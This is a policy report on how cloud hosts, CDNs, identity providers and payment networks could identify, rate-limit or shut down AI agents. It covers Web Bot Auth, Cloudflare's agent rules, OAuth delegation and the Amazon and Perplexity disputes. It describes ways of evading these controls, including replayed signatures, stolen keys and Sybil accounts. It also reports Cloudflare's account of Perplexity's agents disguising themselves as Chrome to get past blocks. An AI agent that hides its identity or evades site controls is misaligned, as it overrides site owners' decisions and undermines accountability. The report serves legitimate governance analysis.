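# Enforcing rules on AI agents through cloud hosts, content delivery networks, payment networks and identity providers

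## Which companies stand between an AI agent and the systems it acts on?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as browsing websites, running code or paying for goods, with little step-by-step direction from a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which only exchange text with their users, and from ordinary software, which needs exact instructions. An agent can act on outside systems, such as a flight-booking website, and work from a vague request. Agents had "entered the mainstream" by March 2026, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and could be held responsible for it.

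Most agents depend on companies other than their operator. They run on rented servers, reach websites through networks that filter traffic, log in with credentials that another company vouches for, and pay over card networks. These companies are infrastructure intermediaries, meaning they provide services that sites and agents need but do not run the sites or agents. Goodman (2024), in *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation*, puts web hosts, content delivery networks, domain registrars and internet service providers in an "infrastructure layer" beneath the sites that people use, and treats payment processors as its financial counterpart. Each may offer an enforcement point, a place where someone can apply a rule because the activity has to pass through it. Governments and companies have long used such points against spam, piracy and extremist forums, but whether they would work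 on AI agents is a newer question.

Kang (2013) revisited a 1998 diagram of online commerce in which two facilitators, a communications provider and a payment provider, stood between an individual and a merchant. When an AI agent makes the purchase, the individual's side includes a user, a model, the software around the model and whoever supplies the computers, and the merchant often cannot tell how these fit together.

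### One flight, from request to ticket

Airlines were already dealing with this in 2026. *How shopping and paying for travel is changing*, a slide deck by Hoyles for the airline association IATA, gives a sample request: "Find me somewhere warm next weekend, direct from Geneva, under CHF 500." Suppose a user types that into an agent and lets it book the trip.

The model has to run somewhere, and it is connected to other systems by what developers call a scaffold, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the additional software that gives a model tools, memory and access to services. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and the current state of the task, such as the text of a fare page. The model returns a next action, such as "select the 14:10 departure". The scaffold carries out the action and sends back the result. This repeats until the agent has a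 ticket or stops without one.

If the model's developer serves it over the internet, each turn of that loop passes through the developer's machines. The developer can therefore see the request, the pages the scaffold passes along and the actions the model proposes, which gives it the best view in the chain of what the agent is for. It knows less about the people involved, and when the paying customer is a travel start-up, it may know the start-up but nothing about the traveller. It learns what happened on the airline's site only from what the scaffold sends back. The developer can refuse a request, cap the customer's usage, charge by volume, suspend the account or report it to the authorities.

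A cloud host that only rents out computers sees much less. It has the customer's account and billing details, the number of machines and hours used, and the volume and destinations of network traffic. It does not ordinarily read what its customers' programs are doing, so a server running a flight agent can look much like any other. The host's control is less precise but in one respect greater, because it can switch the machine off. Hosts reserve that right in acceptable-use policies, and Amazon Web Services invoked its own when it stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010, as Goodman recounts. This power has led to proposals to make compute providers regulatory intermediaries, which *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews.

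Next the agent opens the airline's website. Many large sites sit behind a content delivery network, or CDN, which receives each request first, filters it and passes on what it accepts. A CDN works on the site's behalf and usually decrypts the traffic. It can read the sender's network address, the pages requested, the timing and the label the browser sends to identify itself. It never receives the user's instruction or the model's reasoning. It may not be able to detect the agent either, because an agent that drives the user's own browser on the user's own laptop sends requests from the same address, with the same cookies, as the user would. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under which automated clients sign their requests, would give honest operators a way to identify their agents. The CDN can block the request, slow it down, require the client to pass a test, or charge for access if the site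 wants that. It can also use what it has learned about an abusive client to protect the other sites it serves.

Much of the power to turn agents away belongs to the site. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines barred personal AI agents from completing bookings, as PYMNTS's *United Airlines Blocks AI Bots From Booking Flights* (2026) reports. United said that sharing account credentials with third-party assistants can expose sensitive information, and that the assistants may make unintended purchases or spend a customer's miles, according to CBS News as cited in Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The merchant writes such a rule and can have it enforced by a CDN, among others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that existing law and terms of service leave platforms and cloud security providers "practically unlimited discretion"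 to turn agents away.

An agent can buy a ticket through an aggregator's API without loading the airline's own pages, so a filter in front of those pages will not catch it. United said it would also restrict agents indirectly, through travel agencies and aggregators.

The agent must log in to use the traveller's saved details or miles. An identity provider is a service that confirms to other services who or what is logging in, and how much it sees depends on how the user gave the agent access. If the user shared a password, the provider sees a successful login in the user's name, perhaps from an unfamiliar internet address. The better method is delegation, in which the user grants the agent limited authority that can be revoked. Delegation usually uses the OAuth protocol. The user approves a request at the provider, which then issues the agent's software a token listing what the agent may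 do. The provider therefore has a record of which software asked for access, to whose account and with what permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) counts OAuth among the established mechanisms for agents, and lists services such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID that manage an agent's identity over its lifetime.

Neither method shows the identity provider what the agent does after the login, such as how many seats it buys. The provider can refuse the login, require the user to confirm again, suspend the account, warn the airline, or revoke the token so that services stop accepting it. Some services don't check with the provider each time they receive a token, so a revoked token may keep working there until it expires.

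The last step is payment. The airline's bank sends the charge through a network such as Mastercard or Visa to the traveller's bank, which approves or declines it. The network and the banks see the card, the merchant, the amount and the time, but by default they do not see the conversation that led to the purchase or whether a person placed the order. The traveller's bank can also cap spending or freeze the card. The network can set fees and rules, and it can require banks to drop a merchant. Banks also report suspicious transactions to the authorities, so payment has the most established reporting practice of any step.

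Payment companies are now trying to connect a user's conversation with an agent to the payment that follows. On 12 November 2026, the day after United's announcement, Mastercard and three other companies said that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the agent came from Booked AI and fetched live fares through the travel distributor Travelport. A fourth firm, Basis Theory, kept the card details in a vault, and the agent never received the card number. The user approved a specific booking and price, and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent tied that approval to the transaction. The payment would have stopped if the two had not matched, and any further purchase needed a new approval.

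This was a demonstration that did not disclose the airline, flight or fare, so it is evidence that the parts work together, but not that they withstand attack. The check only compares the charge with what the user approved, so it catches an agent that buys the wrong ticket but does not stop a user from approving a fraud.

Three other kinds of company can act against a website's address or certificate. A domain registrar, which registers web addresses for their owners, can suspend an address. An operator in the domain name system (DNS), which translates those addresses into the numbers that computers use, can decline to translate one. A certificate authority, which issues the digital certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site, can revoke a certificate, and browsers may then warn visitors away. These measures affect an agent only if it relies on a named site,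 for example to collect instructions.

No single company in this chain has all the relevant information. The developer may know the purpose but not the traveller, while the bank knows the traveller but not the purpose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty for regulators, who usually assume that the business they regulate understands and controls what it does. With agents, much of that knowledge and control lies elsewhere in the supply chain.

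### Identification, rate limits and shutdown

"Controlling" an agent can mean several things that are easily confused. One is identification, which means connecting an action to something stable. The weakest form establishes only that a visitor is automated. A stronger form recognises the same agent when it returns, and the strongest leads to a person or company that can answer for it. Hoyles notes that airlines want to know both who or what is acting for the customer and what authority it has. These are separate questions, because an agent can prove who operates it without having permission to spend the traveller's miles.

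A rate limit caps how many requests or actions one party may make in a given time. It does not require the party's name, but it does require something to count by, such as a network address, an account or a card. The harder it is to obtain many of these, the better the limit works. If a site allows ten bookings an hour per account and an operator can open a thousand accounts, the operator can make ten thousand bookings an hour. Security researchers call the use of many false identities by one party a Sybil attack.

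Shutdown is the most ambiguous of the three because each company can stop a different part of the agent. A cloud host can stop the program. A developer can stop responding to the program's requests, which leaves it running with no model to direct it. If an identity provider revokes a token or a bank freezes a card, the agent can no longer log in or pay, but it can still do everything else. Whoever orders a shutdown must also decide how much to shut down. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, history, memory and tools. Thousands of instances may share a model and behave differently, so a fault in one could justify stopping that copy, suspending its user, or withdrawing the whole product. A shutdown can also interrupt a transaction. In the Mastercard demonstration, the ticket came after the payment, so a shutdown between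 those steps could have left a traveller with a charge and no seat.

### Agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. In their road-safety analogy, training an AI model to behave well is like driver education, and agent infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such infrastructure "increasingly important" for security and monitoring.

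They give it three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. It includes identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and then linking it to an agent, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. The link need not be public, since a trusted third party could hold the name and release it only for legal action. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with others, for example through separate channels that keep agent traffic apart from human traffic, or layers that let a user step in before an action goes through. Response infrastructure detects harmful actions and remedies them, through incident reports and rollbacks. The traveller who was charged but got no seat would need a rollback, which undoes what an agent did.

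Identification fits under attribution, and rate limits are one way of shaping interaction. Shutdown fits less well, because the response tools in their catalogue report and repair damage but do not switch anything off. The catalogue also excludes the systems an agent needs in order to run, such as cloud compute. This report still counts cloud hosts as infrastructure intermediaries, mainly because they can stop a program.

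Adoption is harder than design. An agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, as Chan and colleagues point out, while rollbacks and oversight layers help even if few others use them. Some operators would adopt an ID more willingly than others, so three kinds of agent need to be considered separately.

Some agents have operators who cooperate. Booked AI's operator wanted the airline and the card network to accept its agent, so it had good reason to follow their procedures. American Express Global Business Travel had the same incentive with the corporate travel service it launched inside Anthropic's assistant Claude in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel*, 2026). For agents like these, the problem is mostly one of common standards.

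Other agents run on mainstream services under careless or dishonest operators. One might retry a failed booking all night and buy six tickets, while another might send scam messages from an ordinary paid account. Nobody designed these agents to escape control. They leave account records, payment details and logs with companies that can act if someone notices the problem.

Some operators set out to avoid control. They may use stolen credentials, disguised network addresses and open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that capable open-weight models make control through computing power partly obsolete, because deployment no longer depends on a small number of cloud providers. Running a model at home bypasses the developer and the cloud host, but an agent buying a plane ticket still has to reach an airline and pay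 it. An agent that only sends messages or probes other computers for weaknesses depends on fewer companies that could stop it.

Membership of these groups can change. If a traveller's openly declared agent is banned, the traveller might let it pose as an ordinary browser next time. A rule meant to control agents could therefore lead a law-abiding user to hide one.

### When enforcement through a third party makes sense

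Legal scholars were studying this kind of enforcement well before the web. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He had accountants and lawyers in mind, whose refusal to sign off can stop a fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later carried the framework over to internet companies and quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty. In plain words they are these:

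1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties that the law can realistically impose on the wrongdoers do not deter it. They may be anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay.
2. The gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to step in. If the misconduct already costs the company money, it may police it without any legal duty.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". A refusal achieves little if the wrongdoer can go to a competitor, or do without the service.
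4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. It has to be able to tell the bad customer from the good one, and doing so must not cost more than it is worth.

Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties, such as customers who face extra checks or lose a service because a gatekeeper is unwilling to take the risk.

The gatekeeper's task also matters. Zittrain describes Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who watch over a client through a long relationship. A bank that reports a strange payment is acting as a whistleblower, and a CDN that blocks an address is acting as a bouncer. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, complicates the third condition. Competing banks each have a reason to screen slightly harder than their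 rivals, so that money launderers go elsewhere. This raises everyone's costs and moves some of the laundering instead of preventing it.

*Beyond Gatekeeping* (Thompson, 2015) points out that Kraakman's four conditions address practicality and cost but leave out an intermediary's reasons for a decision and its authority to make it. A company could therefore meet all four and still cut off the wrong people for poor reasons.

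## Can content delivery networks make agents identify themselves?

A content delivery network (CDN) filters requests for many websites, so one company's rule about how agents identify themselves can apply to all of them. For most of the web's history, a CDN had two main clues to who sent a request. One was the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or program sends to identify itself. The other was the IP address, the number of the network connection the request came from.

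Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and an honest agent may have a reason to send a misleading one. Meunier and Major explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) that an agent that drives the Chromium browser may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even if its operator wants the site to know that it is an agent.

IP addresses are harder to fake, but they often identify the wrong party. An agent on a rented server sends its requests from an address that belongs to the cloud host, and other customers may share that address or use it later. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major note that this is expensive, takes specialist knowledge, and may leave the buyer with the previous owners' bad reputation. An operator could also agree on a password with each site, which works for a few partners but not for an agent that might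 visit any site on the web.

Honest agents suffer from this too. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a slide deck from the team behind a widely used test for telling people from bots, describes agents as "guilty by association". Abusers rely on automation, so anti-abuse systems put much of their effort into detecting it, and an agent that a site would welcome also looks automated.

### How Web Bot Auth works

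Web Bot Auth gives an agent a way to prove a link to a known web address. It relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's platform keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one. Suppose the flight-booking agent runs in a browser on a platform's servers and opens an airline's website:

1. Beforehand, the platform publishes its public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own website.
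2. For each request, the platform's software picks out the parts it will sign. These must include the airline's domain or the full address of the page, along with the web address of the platform's directory.
3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint that shows which key it used, and the tag "web-bot-auth", which marks what the signature is for. It signs all of this and attaches the result to the request in three extra header lines.
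4. The airline's CDN reads those lines. If it does not already hold the public key, it can fetch the directory.
5. The CDN checks the expiry time and the tag, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and tests that text against the signature with the public key. If someone has changed a signed part or used a different key, the test fails.

Signed requests have an expiry time because somebody might capture one and send it again. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest CDNs, says in its set-up guide, *Web Bot Auth*, that a minute is often enough. The difference matters because the minimum signature covers only the airline's domain, so until it expires, anyone who has captured it can attach it to a request for any page or action on that site. A platform can narrow the signature to one page, and can cover the contents of an order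 by signing a digest of them, but the draft requires neither. The risk from a captured signature is small for a crawler that only reads pages but larger for an agent that buys tickets.

When a check fails under the draft, a site may reject a request whose headers it cannot read, ask an unsigned client to sign, or tell a client that it has reused a signature too often. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) describes a softer response, in which Cloudflare falls back on its older ways of detecting bots rather than blocking the request outright. The company said it would make this response stricter as the system matured.

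### What a valid signature proves

Under Meunier and Major's narrow definition of identification, a valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a given web address signed the covered parts of the request. From that, the site can usually tell which platform sent the request. The signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol also leaves identifying the human user to identity providers.

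Signatures leave a serious gap where many customers share one platform. Browserbase, for example, supplies remote browsers to other companies' AI products. A signature made with its key looks the same whether the customer is booking a holiday or testing stolen card numbers. In its slides, Google called this a central problem because mixing many users' traffic "makes anti-abuse much harder". Google wanted to separate users' traffic by pseudonym, so that sites would not punish everyone on a platform for what a few people did. It said it did not need to know who the users were.

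An operator can also abandon its web address and start again at a new one. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. An operator has reason to keep its address if its record is good and to change it if its record is bad. A site can therefore use signatures to decide whom to favour more easily than to keep out an operator it has banned.

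Stolen keys are another weak point, because the draft defines no way to revoke them. The operator can only delete the key from its directory and wait for each site to refresh its copy. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so under that setting a thief could go on using the key for up to a day after the operator deletes it.

Web Bot Auth builds on a finished standard for signing web messages, but its rules for applying that standard to bots are still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. The group's current text, written by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, dates from 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's record for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group meant to send its specifications to the IETF's approving body by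 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, but the September text had not reached that body. It will lapse on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

Changes between drafts can make agents fail verification. The September draft, the newest, requires a "key" parameter in the signed text. Cloudflare's set-up guide follows earlier drafts, lists that parameter as unsupported, and warns that verification will fail if it is present.

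### From identification to enforcement

A signature only helps a site recognise an agent. The site and its CDN then apply rules to decide how to treat the agent. Cloudflare's rules are the most developed.

Cloudflare has long kept a list of verified bots, whose operators are open about who they are and what their bots do, such as indexing pages for search. Applicants used to submit IP ranges or domain records, which Cloudflare checked partly by hand. In July 2025 it began to favour applicants who sign their requests. It also required them to register, because its verification service checks for a key already on file. Meunier and Major's open protocol is meant to let any agent identify itself to any site without a prior relationship, but operators must still apply to Cloudflare for it to recognise their agents.

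In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category called signed agents. Lee's *The age of agents* explains that a verified bot works for the company that runs it, while an end user directs a signed agent. A signed agent's platform must sign its requests and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first four platforms on the list were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare itself has products in both categories. Its remote-browser product counts as a signed agent, while a web-scanning service it runs on top of that product counts as a verified bot and signs with a separate identity.

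Cloudflare changed the meaning of "verified" in July 2026. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, sorted AI traffic into three main uses, each of which a site owner can allow, block everywhere or block only on pages with ads:

- Search covers bots that index pages in order to answer questions later.
- Agent covers software that acts for a person, usually in real time, including chatbots that fetch a page to answer a question and agents that drive a browser.
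- Training covers crawlers that collect material for training AI models.

Until then, Cloudflare had let verified bots in by default. Now a verified bot gets in only if the site's setting for its category allows it. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. To earn verified status, an operator has to represent itself honestly and not abuse the access it receives.

Lee and Becker also announced defaults for domains joining Cloudflare from 15 September 2026. These would block Agent and Training traffic on pages with ads but still allow Search traffic. They reasoned that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page. Agents could still use an airline's booking page if it had no ads, but the defaults would block them from a travel magazine's pages with ads unless the owner changed the setting.

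Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. The July rules would have blocked these crawlers on every site that had chosen to block training, so those sites could have disappeared from search results. In August, Cloudflare offered such crawlers continued access if their operators met four disclosure conditions, as Rijo reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). Cloudflare did not change the options for Search and Agent traffic.

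The final version, which Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced on 15 September, lets a site keep the three crawlers for search while telling them not to train on its pages. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, points out that this gives up some enforcement, because Cloudflare blocks training-only crawlers itself but relies on the owners of these three to follow the site's instructions after fetching the page. Sites give those instructions in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may do, and Microsoft does not plan to honour the new instruction until early 2027. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while fewer than 1% block search. A CDN can't easily exclude a crawler when nearly every site wants the traffic it brings, and popular shopping agents could one day be just as hard to exclude.

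Cloudflare's main sanction is to revoke a bot's verified status. A bot that Cloudflare catches violating a site's stated limits on reuse of its content loses access to sites that rely on the default. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth", because more than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare. The sanction is a far greater threat to a company with a reputation to protect than to an operator who never applied for verification.

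The new rules also weaken the reason to apply. Under the September default, new sites block declared agents on pages with ads, which gives users a reason to hide their agents. This conflicts with Lee and Becker's view that honesty should earn a bot more access. They recognise a similar problem among crawlers, where the advantages of established search companies push newcomers towards evasion.

### Reaching one user instead of the whole platform

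In November 2026 Cloudflare turned to personal agents that run on remote computers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that such agents act as intermediaries that hide the user from the website. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, summarises the company's case, which lists 14 problems, including disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles that agents read without anyone seeing an ad, and says that websites bear the burden of nearly all of them. Sites used to be able to block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask people to visit directly, but Cloudflare argues that this stops working once most visits come through agents.

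Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls that site owners can use now. Owners can see which personal agents visit, and they can choose to block some agents only on pages with ads. They can also act against a single account behind a shared agent by using its Hashed User ID, a scrambled value that identifies the account without naming its owner. If one customer of a shopping agent keeps placing fraudulent orders, the store can refuse that customer and still serve the others.

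This is close to what Google had asked for sixteen months earlier. It fills a gap left by signatures, but it depends on the platform to separate its users truthfully and stop banned users from opening new accounts. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take the wider problem to standards bodies, though Rijo notes that it did not name the members.

Other providers check signatures too. In November 2025, Amazon Web Services added support for Web Bot Auth to its web firewall for sites behind its CDN, CloudFront, and customers can write rules based on the result of the signature check. Cloudflare's categories give site owners a simple choice about kinds of traffic. Google's slides put more weight on shared reputation, under which a platform would be judged by how its users behave. Bad users would hurt their platform's reputation, giving it a reason to remove them. Anti-abuse services would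 report bad interactions to the platform so it could act against the users responsible. The IETF draft supports either approach because it leaves decisions about trust and policy to others.

### How much agent traffic identifies itself?

The published figures are of little help with this question. FutureCIO's *Cloudflare unveils new tools and integrations* (2026) reported in July that AI agents generate more than half of all web requests. But it quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying only that most internet traffic is "non-human", which also includes search crawlers, uptime monitors and attack tools. Four months later Cloudflare was still writing that agent traffic "may eclipse" human browsing in the near future, and, as Rijo observes, it gave no figure for the current level. None of these statements gives the share of agents' requests that carry a signature.

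The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in early 2026, documented 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with developers. It found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests cryptographically. The index relies on what developers disclose, so it could miss a product that signs without saying so, and others may have started signing since. It also counts products rather than requests, so an agent with few users counts as much as one with millions.

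Bots that identify themselves do not always follow a site's rules. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on their institution's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. Bots complied less often as the instructions in robots.txt became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Most of the bots were crawlers, which visit sites on a company's schedule, so the result may not apply to agents that act for a user. Still, it shows why a CDN needs to be able to block bots as well as publish a site's rules.

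Measuring how well CDNs detect unsigned agents is even harder. Cloudflare gives each request a bot score, where 1 means the request is almost certainly automated. Its own remote browser always scores 1, but that browser is easy to detect because it identifies itself. A CDN can count the agents it catches but not the ones it mistakes for people, because it records those as people. To measure the miss rate, researchers would have to run controlled trials, sending known agents to protected sites and recording how many get through.

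### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still reaching their pages after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked its two declared bots.

In a test, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay out, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details of their content. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Cloudflare put this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from a declared Perplexity bot. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read the robots.txt file and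 stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared traffic. It said its systems had already scored all the disguised requests it observed as automated.

Perplexity said that Cloudflare had mistaken Browserbase's traffic for Perplexity's, and that it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. It also argued that its software was not crawling in the usual sense, because it fetched pages to answer a question a user had just asked and did not store their contents for training. On this view, the software is the user's assistant, and a site that would let the user read a page has no good reason to refuse the assistant.

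Perplexity's reply is more convincing about the volume of disguised traffic than about Cloudflare's test. If Browserbase's other customers sent most of that traffic, Cloudflare's figure of several million is far too high. But that would not explain how Perplexity could describe sites that had told every bot to stay out. Perplexity's argument about assistants does address the test, since Cloudflare's staff were the users asking, but it only defends visiting the sites, not doing so in disguise.

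Signatures would have settled only part of this dispute. Browserbase joined Cloudflare's list of signed agents later that month, so a site could confirm that a request came from Browserbase, but the signature alone would not show whether Perplexity or another customer was behind it. Cloudflare has since accepted part of Perplexity's argument. Its Agent category treats fetching a page for a user as different from crawling for training, but a site can still refuse the request.

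### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon made a similar complaint in a lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Amazon objected that Comet did not disclose when an agent was shopping and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity called Amazon's reading an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at breaking and entering.

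In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. The court had put the order on hold by early April, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order.

The panel's decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests Amazon's pages as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The statute punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access. The judges took "whoever" to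 mean a person and held that the assistant is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason, even though that law may define access more broadly.

Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Amazon also relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held a social media aggregator, Power Ventures, liable to Facebook. The panel did not choose between the two sides' comparisons and found that the precedents did not fit cleanly. It held only that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

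The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September 2026 the court left the panel's decision in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The panel had warned in its opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

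The panel ruled only on a temporary order, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims, and the case has gone back to the district court. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, says only that the decision potentially gives AI developers some protection. Amazon can still set terms of service for its site, and the ruling does not stop it from blocking agents by technical means.

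The reasoning best fits agents that run on the user's device, as Comet does. It may not extend to agents such as Muse and Dots that browse from a remote computer, because the operator's own machines contact the website. Agents on the user's device are also the hardest for a CDN to distinguish from the user, so a site in Amazon's position is least able to block them and also has its weakest legal claim against them.

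## Can identity providers tie an agent to someone responsible?

A request signed using Web Bot Auth can show a website which platform an agent came from, but establishing whose agent it is falls to identity providers. Companies such as Google and Microsoft already confirm who is logging in when someone uses a button like "Sign in with Google". They also record which outside software each person has allowed to access their account. For most consumer agents, that record is the closest thing to a link to a responsible person.

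### An hour of calendar access

Suppose the traveller in the flight example wants the agent to find a free weekend in their calendar and touch nothing else. OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol for delegation, handles this in five steps:

1. The agent's software sends the traveller to the identity provider's own page with a request for one permission, to read the calendar.
2. The traveller logs in there and approves the request. The agent never receives the password.
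3. The provider gives the software an access token. In this example the token is a signed record that lists the traveller, the software acting for them, the read-only permission and an expiry time one hour away.
4. The software attaches the token to each request it sends to the calendar service. The service returns the traveller's events but refuses a request to delete one, because the token covers only reading.
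5. Twenty minutes later the agent has found a weekend. The traveller opens the provider's settings page and withdraws the permission, and the provider cancels the token.

OAuth covers what the software may do. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with an ID token containing information about who the user is, which a merchant can check with the provider.

The access token names both parties, but it usually identifies the software as a product, not as an individual agent. A company registers its assistant with the provider once, and every customer's copy uses that registration. If the traveller has two agents from the same company, or one agent passes the job to a helper, the calendar service may be unable to tell them apart. An ordinary token also does not show whether the software is an AI agent or a calendar app.

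### A token for the agent itself

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed an extension to fill this gap. They want a service to be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person permitted the action. Their design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one OpenID Connect already provides.
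- An agent-ID token describes the agent. It can hold anything from a bare identifier to documentation of what the agent can and cannot do.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, links the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check for revocation.

The user registers the agent with the identity provider, or the vendor does so automatically when it creates the agent. A service that trusts the provider then checks that the three tokens match before it lets the agent in.

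The agent-ID token could prevent mistakes as well as abuse. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can only read text, so it offers a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment. If a token had disclosed that limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

Specifying a permission is harder than signing it, because a request such as "sort out my trip" does not translate into a list of allowed actions. South and colleagues recommend limiting the resources an agent can reach, such as folders, databases and websites, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even after someone has tricked the model. A language model could draft the rules from the user's plain words for the user to approve, though South and colleagues acknowledge that people stop reading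 approval requests when they see too many. Resource limits also don't prevent an agent from misusing the resources it is allowed to reach. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can still send a fraudulent email.

The paper presents a design but does not test it. The design accepts an email account, a workplace account or a stronger digital identity as the login, and it can tie an agent to a responsible person only as reliably as that login identifies them. If the login is a newly opened free email account, a website can block the account but has no identified person to sue.

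Standards bodies are still working on the basics. The IETF's OAuth group took up the problem of agents acting for users in June 2026, and several dozen drafts now address parts of it, according to IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). That draft lists seven gaps, including the lack of a standard for a portable audit trail showing which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain of delegation. Even a complete trail would leave legal questions open. *Law at the Speed of AI* says current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority.

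### Agents in a company directory

The problem is easier inside a company, because an employer already knows its staff. Microsoft's Entra, the directory that many organisations use to manage logins, can now give an agent its own entry through Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft was moving to general release in May 2026. Microsoft compares the agent's ID to a car's identification number and says that every agent needs a human sponsor.

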